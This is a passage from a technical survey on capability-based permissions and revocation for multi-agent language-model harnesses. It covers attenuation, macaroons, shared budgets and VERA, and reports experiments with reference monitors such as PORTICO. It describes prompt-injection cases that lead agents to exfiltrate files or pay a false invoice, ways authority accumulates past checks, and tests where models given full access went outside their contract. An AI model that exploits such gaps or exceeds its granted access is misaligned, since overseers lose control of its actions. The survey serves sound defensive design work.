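All these results assume a correct runtime, in which no program can forge a reference and every message reaches only its intended recipient. Odersky and colleagues, for example, have to trust the Scala compiler, their own library and the system that runs the compiled code. If a bug in a harness gave the formatter the reviewer's table of references, none of the proofs would help.

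The model-checking results also cover only what the models contain. Stefan and Mitchell's objects can't create new objects, and their network never holds more than four messages, so the check would miss a flaw that requires five at once. Murray's thesis removes the limit on the number of objects for the membrane, but still treats each object as a simple process that exchanges calls and replies.

The results also assume that programs can affect one another only through the references in the model. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing, for instance, although a program could reveal one bit of a secret by taking longer to finish. Subagents can also affect one another through text, which is a more serious problem than timing.

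Stefan and Mitchell give an example from Tahoe-LAFS, a file system whose capabilities are strings of text. Its designers claimed that anyone with read-only access to a directory could get only read-only access to the files and folders inside it. But a user with full access can save the directory's read-write capability as text in a file there. A read-only user who opens the file can then write to the directory. Tahoe-LAFS can't use a membrane to prevent this because it can't distinguish a capability from other text.

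A working token in a subagent's report gets past a membrane in the same way, and none of the proofs covers it.

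## Whether narrowing every grant stops authority from accumulating

Many designs for agent permissions rest on a much shorter proof than the ones about membranes. Write *K*₀ for the set of capabilities that the root agent holds, and *K*ᵢ for the set that the agent *i* steps below it holds. A parent may give a child only what the parent has:

*K*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *K*ᵢ

The root's set *K*₀ is a subset of itself. If the agent at depth *i* holds nothing outside *K*₀, then neither does its child, because the child's set is a subset of the parent's. By induction, no agent in the chain has a capability that the root lacks, however long the chain is.

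*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proves this for skills, third-party extensions that can hand work to one another. Bhardwaj's tool checks a skill's code before installation, and the paper leaves run-time enforcement to future work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) builds the rule into a policy engine, which rejects any grant wider than the parent's as malformed. In a test on 5,000 random chains of up to six steps, the engine computed the correct set of capabilities every time and refused all 5,000 attempts to pass on a capability that the parent lacked. *AgentCap* (2026) and *DelegateGuard* (2026) apply similar rules at each step.

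### What counts as narrower

To apply the rule, a harness must be able to compare two grants. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture, gives the example that reading customer case 123 is narrower than reading all support records. A harness can confirm this only if it has data identifying case 123 as a support record. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, conclude that such orderings depend on the domain and leave defining them to whoever writes the policy.

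They also distinguish six types of delegation, which a coordinator could use for a reviewer as follows:

- **Full:** the reviewer may do everything the coordinator may do.
- **Scoped:** it may only read, or only use one directory.
- **Conditional:** it may act only in certain circumstances, such as from inside the company network.
- **Depth-bounded:** it may pass its access on through at most *K* further hops. With *K* = 0 it can't delegate at all, and with *K* = 1 it can delegate to a formatter, which must stop there.
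- **Temporal:** its access expires, for example after an hour.
- **Group:** the grant takes effect only if several parties approve it, such as two of three maintainers.

Full delegation passes the subset test, because every set is a subset of itself. A chain of full grants therefore satisfies the induction proof and leaves the formatter with all of the coordinator's authority. The proof shows that authority doesn't grow along a chain, but it shrinks only if some delegator grants less than it holds.

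### Macaroons

A forwarder enforces a narrower grant by standing between the holder and the target. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents the macaroon, a token for cloud services that enforces a narrower grant without an intermediary. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it, but nobody can remove them.

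The construction uses HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. Suppose a storage service has a secret key *K* and gives the coordinator access to all its numbered chunks of data. The coordinator wants to limit the reviewer to chunks 100 to 500, and the reviewer wants the formatter only to read them. Each step uses the previous code as its key:

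```
s0 = HMAC(K,  nonce)                  = 90..fc
s1 = HMAC(s0, "chunk ∈ {100..500}")   = f5..30
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation == read")    = 0a..9f
```

The nonce is a random number that tells the service which key to use. The coordinator's token consists of the nonce and s0. The coordinator computes s1 and gives the reviewer the nonce, the first caveat and s1, but keeps s0 to itself. The reviewer does the same one step further down, so the formatter receives this token:

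```
nonce
chunk ∈ {100..500}
operation == read
0a..9f
```

When the formatter makes a request, the service starts from *K*, recomputes the three codes, and compares the last one with the code in the token. It then checks every caveat against the request, so an attempt to write to chunk 200 fails. If the formatter deletes the caveat about reading, it needs s1 to make the token valid again, and it can't derive s1 from s2. If it adds a caveat that allows chunks 1 to 1,000, it gains nothing, because the older caveat must still hold. The service never has to work out which of two grants is narrower, because adding a caveat can't widen a grant.

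A request made with a macaroon goes straight to the service, however long the delegation chain, and checking it takes one HMAC for the nonce and one for each caveat. But the grantor can no longer cut off access by switching off a caretaker. Birgisson and colleagues instead suggest very short lifetimes, or a caveat that requires fresh proof from a separate revocation service. Only the service that issued a macaroon can verify it, because verification requires the root key. A macaroon is also text that works for anyone who has it, and Birgisson and colleagues note that programs can gain authority "simply by gathering macaroons".

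### An agent with two grantors

The induction proof assumes that each agent has one parent. In practice, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out, delegation among agents can branch and merge. Suppose the coordinator can read the repository, write to it and send mail. It starts a reviewer, and also a publisher that adds release notes to the repository and mails them to users. Both ask the same formatter for help:

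| Grantor | Recipient | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Reviewer | read |
| Coordinator | Publisher | write, mail |
| Reviewer | Formatter | read |
| Publisher | Formatter | write, mail |

Every row obeys the subset rule. Yet the formatter, at the bottom of the graph, has more authority than either of its grantors and exactly as much as the coordinator. If the coordinator withdraws the reviewer's grant, the formatter still has the publisher's.

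*Agent-ZTA* (2026) states the usual limit separately for each path of delegation. Write *D*ⱼ for the intersection of all the grants along path *j*. An agent that *m* paths lead to can hold

*D*₁ ∪ *D*₂ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₘ

Each *D*ⱼ can only shrink as its path gets longer, but the union can grow with every new path. The union never exceeds what the root holds, so the original guarantee is still true, but it is a very weak limit on an agent that many others use.

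Ibrahim and Li's published rules let an agent accumulate authority from several people. An agent may view a folder if any of the folder's human viewers has delegated to it, directly or through other agents, and if it has a session in the folder's scope. An agent that works for two people can therefore view any folder that either of them can, as long as it has a session in that folder's scope.

A harness can require each request to name the grant behind it. A formatter tidying a file for the reviewer then can't write to the repository by mistake. But a formatter following an injected instruction can still read under one grant and send mail under the other. Starting a separate formatter for each grantor restores the delegation tree, in which each subagent has only one grantor. This adds little overhead, because a new subagent is mostly a new conversation with the same model.

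### Acting for another agent

Separate formatters help only if they can't get each other to act. Suppose the first can read the repository, the second can send mail, and the two can exchange messages. The first can copy a file into a message and the second can mail it, though neither has gained a permission. A membrane between them would wrap any references they exchanged, but it would let the file's text through.

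Parents can act for their children in the same way. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) considers a data owner who sets a ceiling on what a customer's subagents may look up. It concedes that the customer's main agent can do the lookup itself and paste the result into a subagent's prompt, so the subagent may still learn what the ceiling stops it from fetching.

Narrowing the grants reduces the agents' permissions, but it doesn't lower *T*, the pessimistic bound on their authority, as long as messages still connect them. To lower *T*, a designer has to cut the connection or limit what the publisher will do for others. For example, ordinary code could accept a version number from the formatter, fetch the approved release note for that version, and mail it to a fixed list. The formatter could then trigger an announcement but couldn't choose its text or recipients.

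### Harmless permissions that combine

Even an agent with only one grantor can do harm by combining two permissions that are harmless separately. A reviewer may need to read confidential files and mail its report. With both permissions, it can mail the confidential files to a stranger, and both steps would pass if each action were checked separately.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a minimal model of this. One agent has capability *u*₁, another has *u*₂, and a rule of the system is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce a forbidden result *f*:

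{*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*

Each agent passes a safety check because it can't reach *f* alone, but the two can reach it together. A map that records only links between single capabilities can't represent a rule that requires two capabilities together, unless its author adds an artificial node for the pair.

Spera examined 900 records of agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and found such dependencies in 42.6% of them. These mostly reflect how tools normally work. A travel-booking agent, for instance, may need both a price and a visa check before it can book a flight. The figure shows that combinations are too common to treat as exceptions, but it doesn't measure how many are harmful.

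The harm can also occur without a way to send anything out. Surapani and colleagues describe an assistant that can read a user's calendar, location, mail and contacts, and can infer relationships that none of the four reveals alone. Removing its write permission wouldn't prevent these inferences. They list limiting this kind of aggregation among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

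### Copied budgets

Copying a permission to spend money increases the total that can be spent, whereas copying a permission to read a file allows nothing new. If the coordinator has a limit of $100 and gives each of three children the same limit, every child passes the test of having no more authority than its parent, but together they can spend $300. If each child does the same for three children of its own, the twelve subagents can spend $1,200. Unlike the other ways authority accumulates, this one lets the group exceed what the coordinator was ever allowed.

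*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* requires the children's budgets to total no more than the parent has left. The coordinator could give out 40, 30 and 30. The rule is simple to check, but money that one child doesn't need is unavailable to the others until the coordinator takes it back.

The alternative is a single counter that all the children share, which a forwarder can keep:

```js
function makeBudget(pay, limit) {
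  let left = limit;
  return amount => {
    if (!(amount > 0 && amount <= left)) throw new Error("over budget");
    left -= amount;
    return pay(amount);
  };
}

const budget = makeBudget(pay, 100);   // give this one object to all three
```

Calling `makeBudget(pay, 100)` once per child would bring the problem back, because each child would get its own limit of 100 dollars. Keeping the counter in a database would also bring it back if reading and updating were separate steps, because two children could both see the last 10 dollars and both spend them. With macaroons, every token derived from the original carries its "at most 100" caveat, but the service has to keep the running total itself. It can index that total by the nonce, which all those tokens share.

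*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves a version of the induction result that includes budgets. The proof needs each child to start from the amount its parent has already used, since otherwise every new agent would start from zero. That is enough for a chain of agents, but siblings must also update a common total. Without one, if the coordinator has spent 20 of its 100, three children that each start at 20 can still spend 80 apiece, or 240 in all.

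### Whether attenuation removes the confused deputy

Tallam makes a stronger claim, that attenuation "forecloses the classical Confused Deputy problem". The argument relies on a rule for what the agent at the end of a chain may do. Its effective authority is the intersection of all the sets along the chain:

*K*\* = *K*₀ ∩ *K*₁ ∩ … ∩ *K*ₙ

If every grant obeys the subset rule, the sets are nested and their intersection is *K*ₙ, the last agent's own set. The intersection differs from *K*ₙ only when some agent has authority from another source, as a deputy does.

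In Hardy's compiler example, the intersection rule stops the user from overwriting the billing file, because the user has no right to that file. But the user has no right to the statistics file either, so the compiler can no longer record its usage statistics, even though the operators gave it a licence to do so.

In much useful delegation, the deputy has authority that its caller lacks. A reviewer that can't send mail asks a publisher to announce a release. An agent that can't write to the main branch asks another to merge its work once the tests pass. Even the read-only filter from the earlier sections is a deputy, because it has access to the full repository and its caller doesn't. The rule also fails when an agent has two grantors and the harness applies it to both at once. The formatter has read access from one grantor and write and mail access from the other, and those two sets have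 no permissions in common.

The compiler could record its statistics on its own behalf, under a separate delegation chain that starts with the operators. It would then have to present the right chain for each write. Capabilities determine which chain that is, whereas intersecting permissions does not.

The rule also does not address the usual source of confusion in language-model agents. Someone who hides an instruction in an email is not in the chain of delegation, so their lack of authority does not narrow the intersection. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices. One message contains a payment request, which the agent forwards to a finance subagent without mentioning that the task is read-only, and the subagent pays with a valid credential. The intersection rule would stop this, because the first agent had no authority to pay. But if the user had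 asked the agent to summarise the invoices and pay the approved ones, every set in the chain would include payment, and the rule would allow the false invoice to be paid.

Attenuation with the intersection rule prevents a deputy from exceeding its callers' authority. This covers one important case of the confused deputy problem, but it also forbids deputies that are supposed to exceed that authority. Tallam's design also uses a separate rule about the history of the session. When Tallam replayed an attack that read a confidential file and then sent it outside, this second rule caught it.

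### Checking the history of a session

Muruaga develops that idea furthest. A scope in this system has four parts: permitted resources *R*, permitted types of action *A*, permitted classes of data *D*, and prohibited combinations of actions *X*. When one agent delegates to another, the harness combines the parent's scope with the scope for the child's role:

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

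A subagent holds only the permissions common to every grant in its chain of delegation, and it inherits every prohibition that applied to its parent. The harness keeps one record of actions for the session and checks each new request against it. If the reviewer has read a confidential file, a formatter further down the chain can't send mail afterwards, even if it has never seen the file. Language models can easily paraphrase a secret, so it helps that the harness doesn't need to recognise the secret in the outgoing text.

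To test the enforcement separately from the model's judgement, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, the system reduced the success rate of attempts to steal data from between 75% and 100%, depending on the domain, to zero. Attacks that needed only one harmful action were harder to stop. Checking each action against the declared task cut destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulative ones from 90.5% to 12.1%. The agents also completed fewer tasks, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

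The guarantee against bad combinations holds only if the harness decides requests one at a time and the list of prohibited combinations is complete. If it decided requests simultaneously, one agent could ask to read while another asked to send, and each would be checked against a record that didn't yet show the other's request. A harmful result that needs ten ingredients, each obtainable in two ways, adds 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to the list. A harness can avoid the list by calculating, as Spera does, everything an agent's current capabilities could produce, but somebody still has to write the rules for how capabilities combine.

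How broadly the list defines its categories also matters. If it bans combining "read" with "send", an agent that has opened a public README can't mail a release note. Banning only "read confidential" with "send" avoids this, but somebody then has to label the confidential files correctly.

Muruaga also assumes that an attacker can't work across sessions. This is a serious gap for coding agents, because they leave files behind. A reviewer could copy a password into a test file in one session, and an agent in the next session, starting with an empty record, could mail the file as ordinary text. To catch this, the harness would have to attach the history to the file as well as to the session.

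Limits on delegation depth keep chains short enough to audit and stop runaway spawning, but authority can still accumulate in a short chain. The formatter with two grantors is only two steps below the coordinator, and the three children with copied budgets are only one step below it. An agent that may not delegate can also carry out another agent's requests itself, which has the same effect as passing on its access.

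The most dependable remedy is to keep dangerous combinations of permissions out of the root coordinator's grant. A subagent can reach the coordinator's level of authority by receiving grants from a second source, getting help from siblings or combining the permissions it holds, but it can't exceed that level without ambient authority or outside help. If the coordinator needs mail only to announce releases, the user can leave mail out of the review task and run the announcement as a separate task, passing only a release note that a person has read between the two. The reviewers and formatters in the review task then can't send mail, even by working together.

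## Which agents should lose authority when one grant is withdrawn

When every agent has a single grantor, withdrawing a grant has an obvious result: the recipient loses its access, and so does every agent below it. The result is less obvious for a formatter with two grantors. Suppose the reviewer and the publisher each give the formatter read access to the repository, and the formatter passes that access on to a spell checker:

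```
coordinator → reviewer  ─┐
                         ├→ formatter → spell checker
coordinator → publisher ─┘
```

The reviewer then withdraws its grant. The formatter still has the publisher's grant, so perhaps nothing should change, but the reviewer may have expected the formatter and the spell checker to stop. Database designers faced the same problem in the 1970s, because database users also pass access on to one another.

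### Recursive revocation in System R

In System R, a database developed at IBM's research laboratory, whoever creates a table has full rights to it. The creator can grant those rights to other users and can let them pass the rights on. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) defines revocation as returning the system's records to what they would have been if the revoked grant had never existed, so any later grant that depended on it must go too.

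When a grant is withdrawn, the system needs to check whether a chain of remaining grants still leads from the table's creator to the recipient. Checking only whether the recipient has a grant from someone else fails when grants form a loop. If the spell checker had granted read access back to the formatter, each would have a grant from the other, and both could keep their access after everyone else had withdrawn their grants.

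System R finds out without tracing the chains, by recording the time of each grant. When a user loses a grant, the system looks for the earliest grant of the same right that the user still has. It deletes every onward grant the user made before that time, then repeats the process for each recipient. Suppose the repository were a table that the coordinator had created, and the later grants came in this order:

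| Time | Grantor | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Reviewer | Formatter |
| 20 | Formatter | Spell checker |
| 30 | Publisher | Formatter |

If the reviewer revokes its grant at time 50, the formatter keeps its access through the publisher, but the spell checker loses its access because at time 20 the formatter had only the reviewer's grant to pass on. If the publisher had made its grant at time 15, the spell checker would have kept its access.

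System R's original design had a flaw. When a grantor repeated a grant to the same recipient, the system kept only the earlier time. Suppose the formatter grants the spell checker access at time 20 and again at time 40. The system records only time 20, so the spell checker loses access when the reviewer revokes its grant at time 50. But the second grant was valid without the reviewer, because the formatter had the publisher's grant by time 40. In 1978 Ronald Fagin corrected the mechanism by storing repeated grants separately, and proved the new version correct.

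### VERA's rule for agents

In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) propose a rule for agents that doesn't depend on the order of the grants. Each permission has a delegation graph, in which an edge from one agent to another represents a grant. Some agents are roots, whose authority everyone accepts without further evidence. Any other agent has the permission as long as at least one path of unrevoked grants leads from a root to that agent.

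Write reach(*G*) for the set of agents that have the permission in graph *G*. Withdrawing a grant *e* should then remove the permission from

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

When a grant *e* is withdrawn, the agents that should lose authority are those that a root could reach before the withdrawal but not after it, because every path from a root to them used *e*. A program can find them by searching the graph twice, once with *e* and once without.

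In the graph at the start of this section, the coordinator is the root and *e* is the reviewer's grant to the formatter. All five agents have the permission before *e* is withdrawn. Afterward, the coordinator can still reach the reviewer and the publisher directly, and the formatter and the spell checker through the publisher. The same agents are reachable before and after, so *T* is empty and no agent should lose access. Cutting the whole subtree below the withdrawn grant, as *DelegateGuard* does, would take the permission away from the formatter and the spell checker and interrupt the publisher's work.

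A cut can also remove too few agents. Suppose the formatter has only the reviewer's grant, and passes its access to a translator at another company:

```
coordinator → reviewer → formatter → translator
[----------- company A -----------]  [company B]
```

All four agents have the permission at first. Without the reviewer's grant to the formatter, only the coordinator and the reviewer would have it, so *T* contains the formatter and the translator. If company A's system cuts off only the agents it administers, the translator keeps its access. Liu and colleagues point out that revocation often stops at such boundaries. For example, deleting a role binding in Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of machines, affects only one namespace.

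Company B may not have the whole graph, so VERA lets it check the result from signed evidence. The evidence includes an intact path from a root for each agent that keeps its access, and a signed list of all the grants the agent had accepted for each one that loses access. Without that list, a dishonest sender could hide the publisher's grant and make the formatter appear cut off. For graphs of 2,000 agents, finding *T* took about 2 milliseconds and checking the evidence took just under half a second. A system does this work when it receives a revocation, not at every tool call.

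The answer is correct only for the revocations that company B has received. VERA does not deliver revocations or protect against a company that signs contradictory records.

The rule also assumes that any one grantor is enough. If two maintainers must both approve access, it should end when either withdraws, even if a path through the other remains. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) handles this by recording each minimal combination of roots that would authorise a piece of work. For example, a job might need either the security and legal teams together or an administrator alone. If the legal team withdraws, the job can continue only on the administrator's authority.

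### Where the two rules disagree

With the times in the table, System R cuts off the spell checker, but VERA does not, because a path now runs through the publisher. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) gives a larger example of the same kind. A user receives a privilege from two people at different times. When the first person withdraws their grant, the user keeps the privilege, but everyone who depended on a grant the user made between those times loses it.

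The rules also differ if the formatter loses all its access and later gets a new grant. System R has deleted the formatter's grant to the spell checker, so the spell checker stays cut off. Under VERA's definition, that grant is still in the graph and unrevoked, so the spell checker regains access along with the formatter. If a coordinator cut off the formatter after a prompt injection and later restored its access, it would also restore access, perhaps unintentionally, to any helper the formatter had authorised during the attack, unless someone had revoked that grant separately.

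The harness has to record who granted what to whom, because a list of current permissions is not enough. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has scheduled a data export before its organisation revokes a grant to the agent's manager. The export must not go ahead if the agent's access came only through the manager, but it may if the organisation had also authorised the agent directly. The list of permissions before the revocation is the same in both cases.

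To measure how much a harness must store, Choi and colleagues consider a chain in which the root authorises agent 1, agent 1 authorises agent 2, and so on. Any agent may also have direct grants from agents further up the chain. These extra grants don't change who has access now, but each could affect who keeps access after some series of revocations. With *N* agents below the root there are *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible extra grants, and the harness needs at least one bit for each to record whether it was made. That comes to 3 bits for three agents, enough to distinguish eight histories, and 45 bits for ten agents.

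A language model may not keep a 45-bit record accurately in its own notes, though a database can easily store one. Choi and colleagues had two models update a short written memory as grants and revocations arrived, then announced another revocation and asked whether an action was still allowed. The cases came in pairs with opposite answers, and a model had to answer both correctly to succeed on a pair. Qwen3.6 succeeded on 57 of 96 pairs using its own notes and on 94 using an exact record of the grants. Gemma 4 succeeded on 61 and 88, respectively. The exact record would have fit in the space the models had for their notes.

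### Two grants withdrawn at once

Suppose the reviewer and the publisher withdraw their grants to the formatter at the same time, and two servers process the requests in parallel. The first server removes no agents because it still finds a path to the formatter through the publisher, and the second does the same because it finds one through the reviewer. When the two empty results are merged, the formatter and the spell checker keep their access, although no path to either of them remains.

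The correct calculation removes both grants before searching the graph again. For a set *R* of withdrawn grants, the agents that lose access are

*T*(*R*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ *R*)

Processing the requests in sequence also works, provided that the second calculation uses the graph left by the first:

*T*({*e*₁, *e*₂}, *G*) = *T*(*e*₁, *G*) ∪ *T*(*e*₂, *G* \ {*e*₁})

When several grants are withdrawn, it is a mistake to compute the effect of each one separately on the original graph and then merge the results. Liu and colleagues tested this method on 39,991 sets of two to four grants in random graphs, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. They chose sets of grants that led to shared agents, where the problem is most likely, so the figure does not estimate how often it would happen in practice. But withdrawing several grants at once is ordinary during an incident,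 when an administrator may shut down a whole project or withdraw everything signed with one stolen key.

### The replay study

Liu and colleagues also tested VERA on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times and extracted 2,000 signed grants from the 500 resulting traces. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one grantor, and in 8 an agent was shared across organisational boundaries.

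They then replayed the traces and withdrew one grant at a time. In the 320 cases where the recipient had another grantor, VERA's rule always preserved the recipient's access, while a subtree cut always removed it. Across all 1,960 withdrawals, the subtree cut removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, compared with 49.0% for a cut confined to one organisation. The confined cut missed at least one agent in each of the 880 cases where the loss of access should have spread to another organisation.

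VERA scored perfectly because the study used VERA's own formula to decide which agents should lose access. The runs were also deterministic, so the 320 cases amount to 16 different withdrawals repeated 20 times. The study does show that the graph can be built from a framework's ordinary events and records of which agent called which. It also shows that a subtree cut would damage workflows with shared agents.

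Replayed traces can't show how often people withdraw a single grant in real use, or what they want to happen when they do. They also can't show whether the other grantor meant its grant to hold independently of the withdrawn one. The study counted a call from one agent to another as a grant if the record named both agents, their organisations and the permission. But a publisher that once asked a formatter to tidy a release note may not have meant to authorise it for anything else.

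Some evidence suggests that shared agents occur outside the laboratory. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 graphs from the source code of 28 LangGraph applications written by other people, and 31 of the graphs had a step that could be reached from more than one other step. The graphs show the possible order of steps, but not who granted authority to whom. Most contained loops, so only 18 were suitable for replay. In those 18, a subtree cut gave the wrong result for 54.9% of the edges.

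### The same graphs with caretakers

In a system built from caretakers, the formatter has two references to the repository, one from the reviewer and one from the publisher. When the reviewer revokes its caretaker, the first reference stops working and the second is unaffected. Because revocation applies to a reference rather than to the agent holding it, nobody has to search a graph or decide whether the formatter as a whole is still authorised.

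The spell checker can keep working if the formatter built the spell checker's forwarder from the publisher's reference. If the formatter used the reviewer's reference, the spell checker's next call fails, even though the formatter could serve it through the publisher. VERA would preserve the spell checker's access in both cases.

The formatter can repair the connection by building a new forwarder from the publisher's reference. A designer could automate this with a forwarder that switches to the publisher's reference when the reviewer's stops working, but then the spell checker might finish the reviewer's cancelled job using the publisher's authority. Zhu and Wang describe this as laundering authority through a shared agent. Their protocol lets work continue only after an explicit move to another root that independently authorises the work.

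Caretakers handle the other two cases without additional mechanisms. The translator's calls pass through the reviewer's caretaker, so revoking that caretaker also stops the translator, even though company A's records don't mention the translator. This would not stop a translator that had its own stub from the repository, as in Horton. Two simultaneous revocations are also safe because each disables a separate caretaker and there are no results to merge.

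The table lists the agents that lose all their read access under each rule:

| Grant withdrawn | Subtree cut | Cut within company A | VERA | Caretakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's, with a shared formatter | Formatter, spell checker | Formatter, spell checker | None | Spell checker, if served through the reviewer's reference |
| Reviewer's, with a translator at company B | Formatter, translator | Formatter | Formatter, translator | Formatter, translator |
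| Reviewer's and publisher's together | Formatter, spell checker | Formatter, spell checker | Formatter, spell checker | Formatter, spell checker |

### Stopping a task and leaving a shared service

When a coordinator cancels a review, all work on the review should stop. But the formatter remains authorised because of the publisher, and VERA's rule doesn't prevent it from using that access to finish the review.

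Griffiths and Wade recognised this problem in their own design. If a manager gives a deputy a privilege to pass on to a clerk, the manager will expect the clerk to lose it when the manager revokes the deputy's grant. But the clerk may keep it because someone else has also granted it to the deputy. The manager can't predict this without seeing the deputy's other grants, which the system doesn't show them. Griffiths and Wade proposed optional labels for grants. When a grantor revokes a labelled grant, the system also removes the recipient's onward grants with the same label, even if the recipient has the same privilege from another source.

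In Redell's system, each copy of a capability comes from exactly one earlier capability. Stacked caretakers have the same property, so they suit a coordinator that must be able to stop a task. The coordinator can create one caretaker for a review and make sure every agent working on the review gets access through it. If one formatter serves two jobs and might mix them up, each job can have its own formatter. When each agent has only one grantor, cutting the subtree and applying VERA's rule give the same result.

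VERA's rule better suits a shared service, such as a formatter that ten teams use to tidy files in a common repository. If one team leaves, the service and the helpers it has started should keep their access for the other nine. But each job should run on a reference from the team that requested it, so that the departing team's unfinished jobs stop.

Which agents should lose authority also depends on why the grant was withdrawn. Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, contrast an employee who moves to another position with one who has abused their rights. It makes sense to keep the permissions the first employee granted and delete those the second granted. Similarly, a coordinator that replaces a slow reviewer may let the formatter finish its file, but if the reviewer has followed an injected instruction, everything it authorised is suspect.

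For the harmless case, Bertino and colleagues propose a revocation that does not cascade. The system takes the privilege from the reviewer and records the coordinator as the grantor of whatever the reviewer had passed on. The formatter can keep working, but the coordinator appears to have made a grant that it didn't choose. They suggest logging who originally made the grant.

According to PostgreSQL's *REVOKE*, if the recipient of a privilege has passed it on, the command to revoke it fails unless the revoker adds `CASCADE`, which also revokes the grants that recipient made. This protects an administrator from cutting people off by accident, but it would be a poor default for a coordinator trying to stop a compromised agent, because the first attempt would fail whenever that agent had already delegated the authority.

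Cramer and Casini examine a harsher kind of revocation, which overrides grants made by others who depend on the revoker. Its effect can depend on timing. Suppose the coordinator has authorised both the reviewer and the formatter directly, and the reviewer is about to authorise the formatter as well. If the coordinator revokes the reviewer's authority first, the formatter is unaffected. If the reviewer's grant arrives first, the formatter loses its access, including what the coordinator gave it directly. When agents run in parallel, the outcome could depend on a few milliseconds. VERA's rule preserves the formatter's access in either order.

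None of these revocations prevents another agent from granting the same access again. Bertino and colleagues therefore add a negative authorisation, which makes a user's existing grants unusable without deleting them and overrides any new ones. Removing the negative authorisation makes the grants usable again. A coordinator could use this to suspend the formatter while someone investigates. The suspension does not extend to agents the formatter has already authorised, so the coordinator would have to block the spell checker separately.

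## Experiments with language-model agents under capability checks

In 2026 several researchers tested language models behind checks like those described so far. In each design, a reference monitor compares the action the model proposes with a record of grants and allows or refuses it. A model that has read a hostile instruction can still propose any action, so the experiments count the proposed actions that take effect. They also measure how much legitimate work the checks prevent, which a proof can't show.

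### A grant that ends with its subgoal

A coding agent often needs a file for a single step but usually keeps access to it until the task ends. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a reference monitor that removes this leftover access. A contract written before the task starts lists what the agent can use from the outset, what else it may request, which events end each extra grant, and which actions are always forbidden.

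In the paper's main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout to `src/api.py` and carry it through to `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file, a test for that file and the command that runs the test. The run then goes like this:

1. The agent tries to read `notes/packaging.md`, which looks relevant. The contract forbids it, so the monitor refuses.
2. The agent requests access to `src/serialization.py`. The contract allows this, so the monitor creates handles for the file, which the agent can use from its next turn. A handle is an opaque label that only the monitor can turn into access.
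3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. The tests pass. The monitor closes the grant and removes the handles.
5. The agent tries one of the old handles, and the monitor refuses it.

After step 4 the agent retains the file's name and probably its contents, but it can't open the file without a new grant. Nothing the agent writes can keep a grant open, because a grant ends or restarts only after an event from a trusted source, such as a test run by the monitor or an approval from an authenticated user. If the model writes that its subgoal is complete, the monitor logs the claim but doesn't change the grant. Ending a grant on an event also avoids guessing how long the work will take, which was the problem with caretakers that expire after a fixed time.

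### What revocation prevented and what it cost

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that made the same grants at the same turns but never closed them. Each version finished the task and stayed within the contract in all ten of its runs. When the agent later tried to reread a temporary file, PORTICO blocked it every time, while the other version always allowed it.

This result follows almost directly from the design, since a system that never revokes handles will always accept an old one. Rereading a file that is already in the conversation also does little harm, so late writes matter more. In six prepared sequences, an agent wrote to a file through a temporary handle and tried to write again after the grant had closed. The version without revocation carried out all six late writes, and PORTICO carried out none. The results were the same in six cases with a live model, Qwen3-Coder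 30B, which used a handle once and then received a planted instruction to use it again. Two of these cases involved files, two Git and two the network. Because the cases were designed to make the agent attempt the misuse, they don't indicate how often an agent would misuse an old grant unprompted.

The comparison gives clearer evidence that revocation can keep agents from finishing tasks. In additional runs on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Santos-Grueiro attributes the gap to grants that closed too early, contracts that offered no way to renew them, and models that didn't request access again. A coordinator that withdraws a subagent's access as soon as its tests pass should let the subagent request more.

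On 37 small repair tasks, each run five times, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs when the agent could request more access, but only about a fifth when it had just its initial access. A fixed list of permitted tools and paths completed 180. In a separate set of 17 scenarios with tempting files in reach, PORTICO carried out no forbidden action, while the fixed list allowed a violation in 82% of runs and an ordinary sandbox in 86%. These percentages somewhat overstate PORTICO's advantage, because the same contract defined what the monitor blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation.

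A small test with newer models had similar results. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted three tasks under PORTICO, and all nine runs stayed within the contract. With full access, GPT-5.5 went outside the contract in two of three runs. Gemini completed only one of its three tasks under PORTICO, but it did no better without revocation.

PORTICO also hides options that the agent can't currently use, on the theory that a model will stop making plans that depend on them. The evidence for this is mixed. In one group of tasks, the monitor blocked 67 proposals with the options hidden and 84 with them shown. In another group, it blocked 48 and 39. No forbidden action took effect either way, so the protection came from the monitor's check rather than from hiding the options.

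### Passing part of a grant to a worker

PORTICO's agent works alone. *DelegateGuard* tests what happens when an agent hands part of its task to another. Each grant in this system is a tuple

*G* = ⟨*h*, *p*, *L*, *O*, *S*, *d*, *r*⟩

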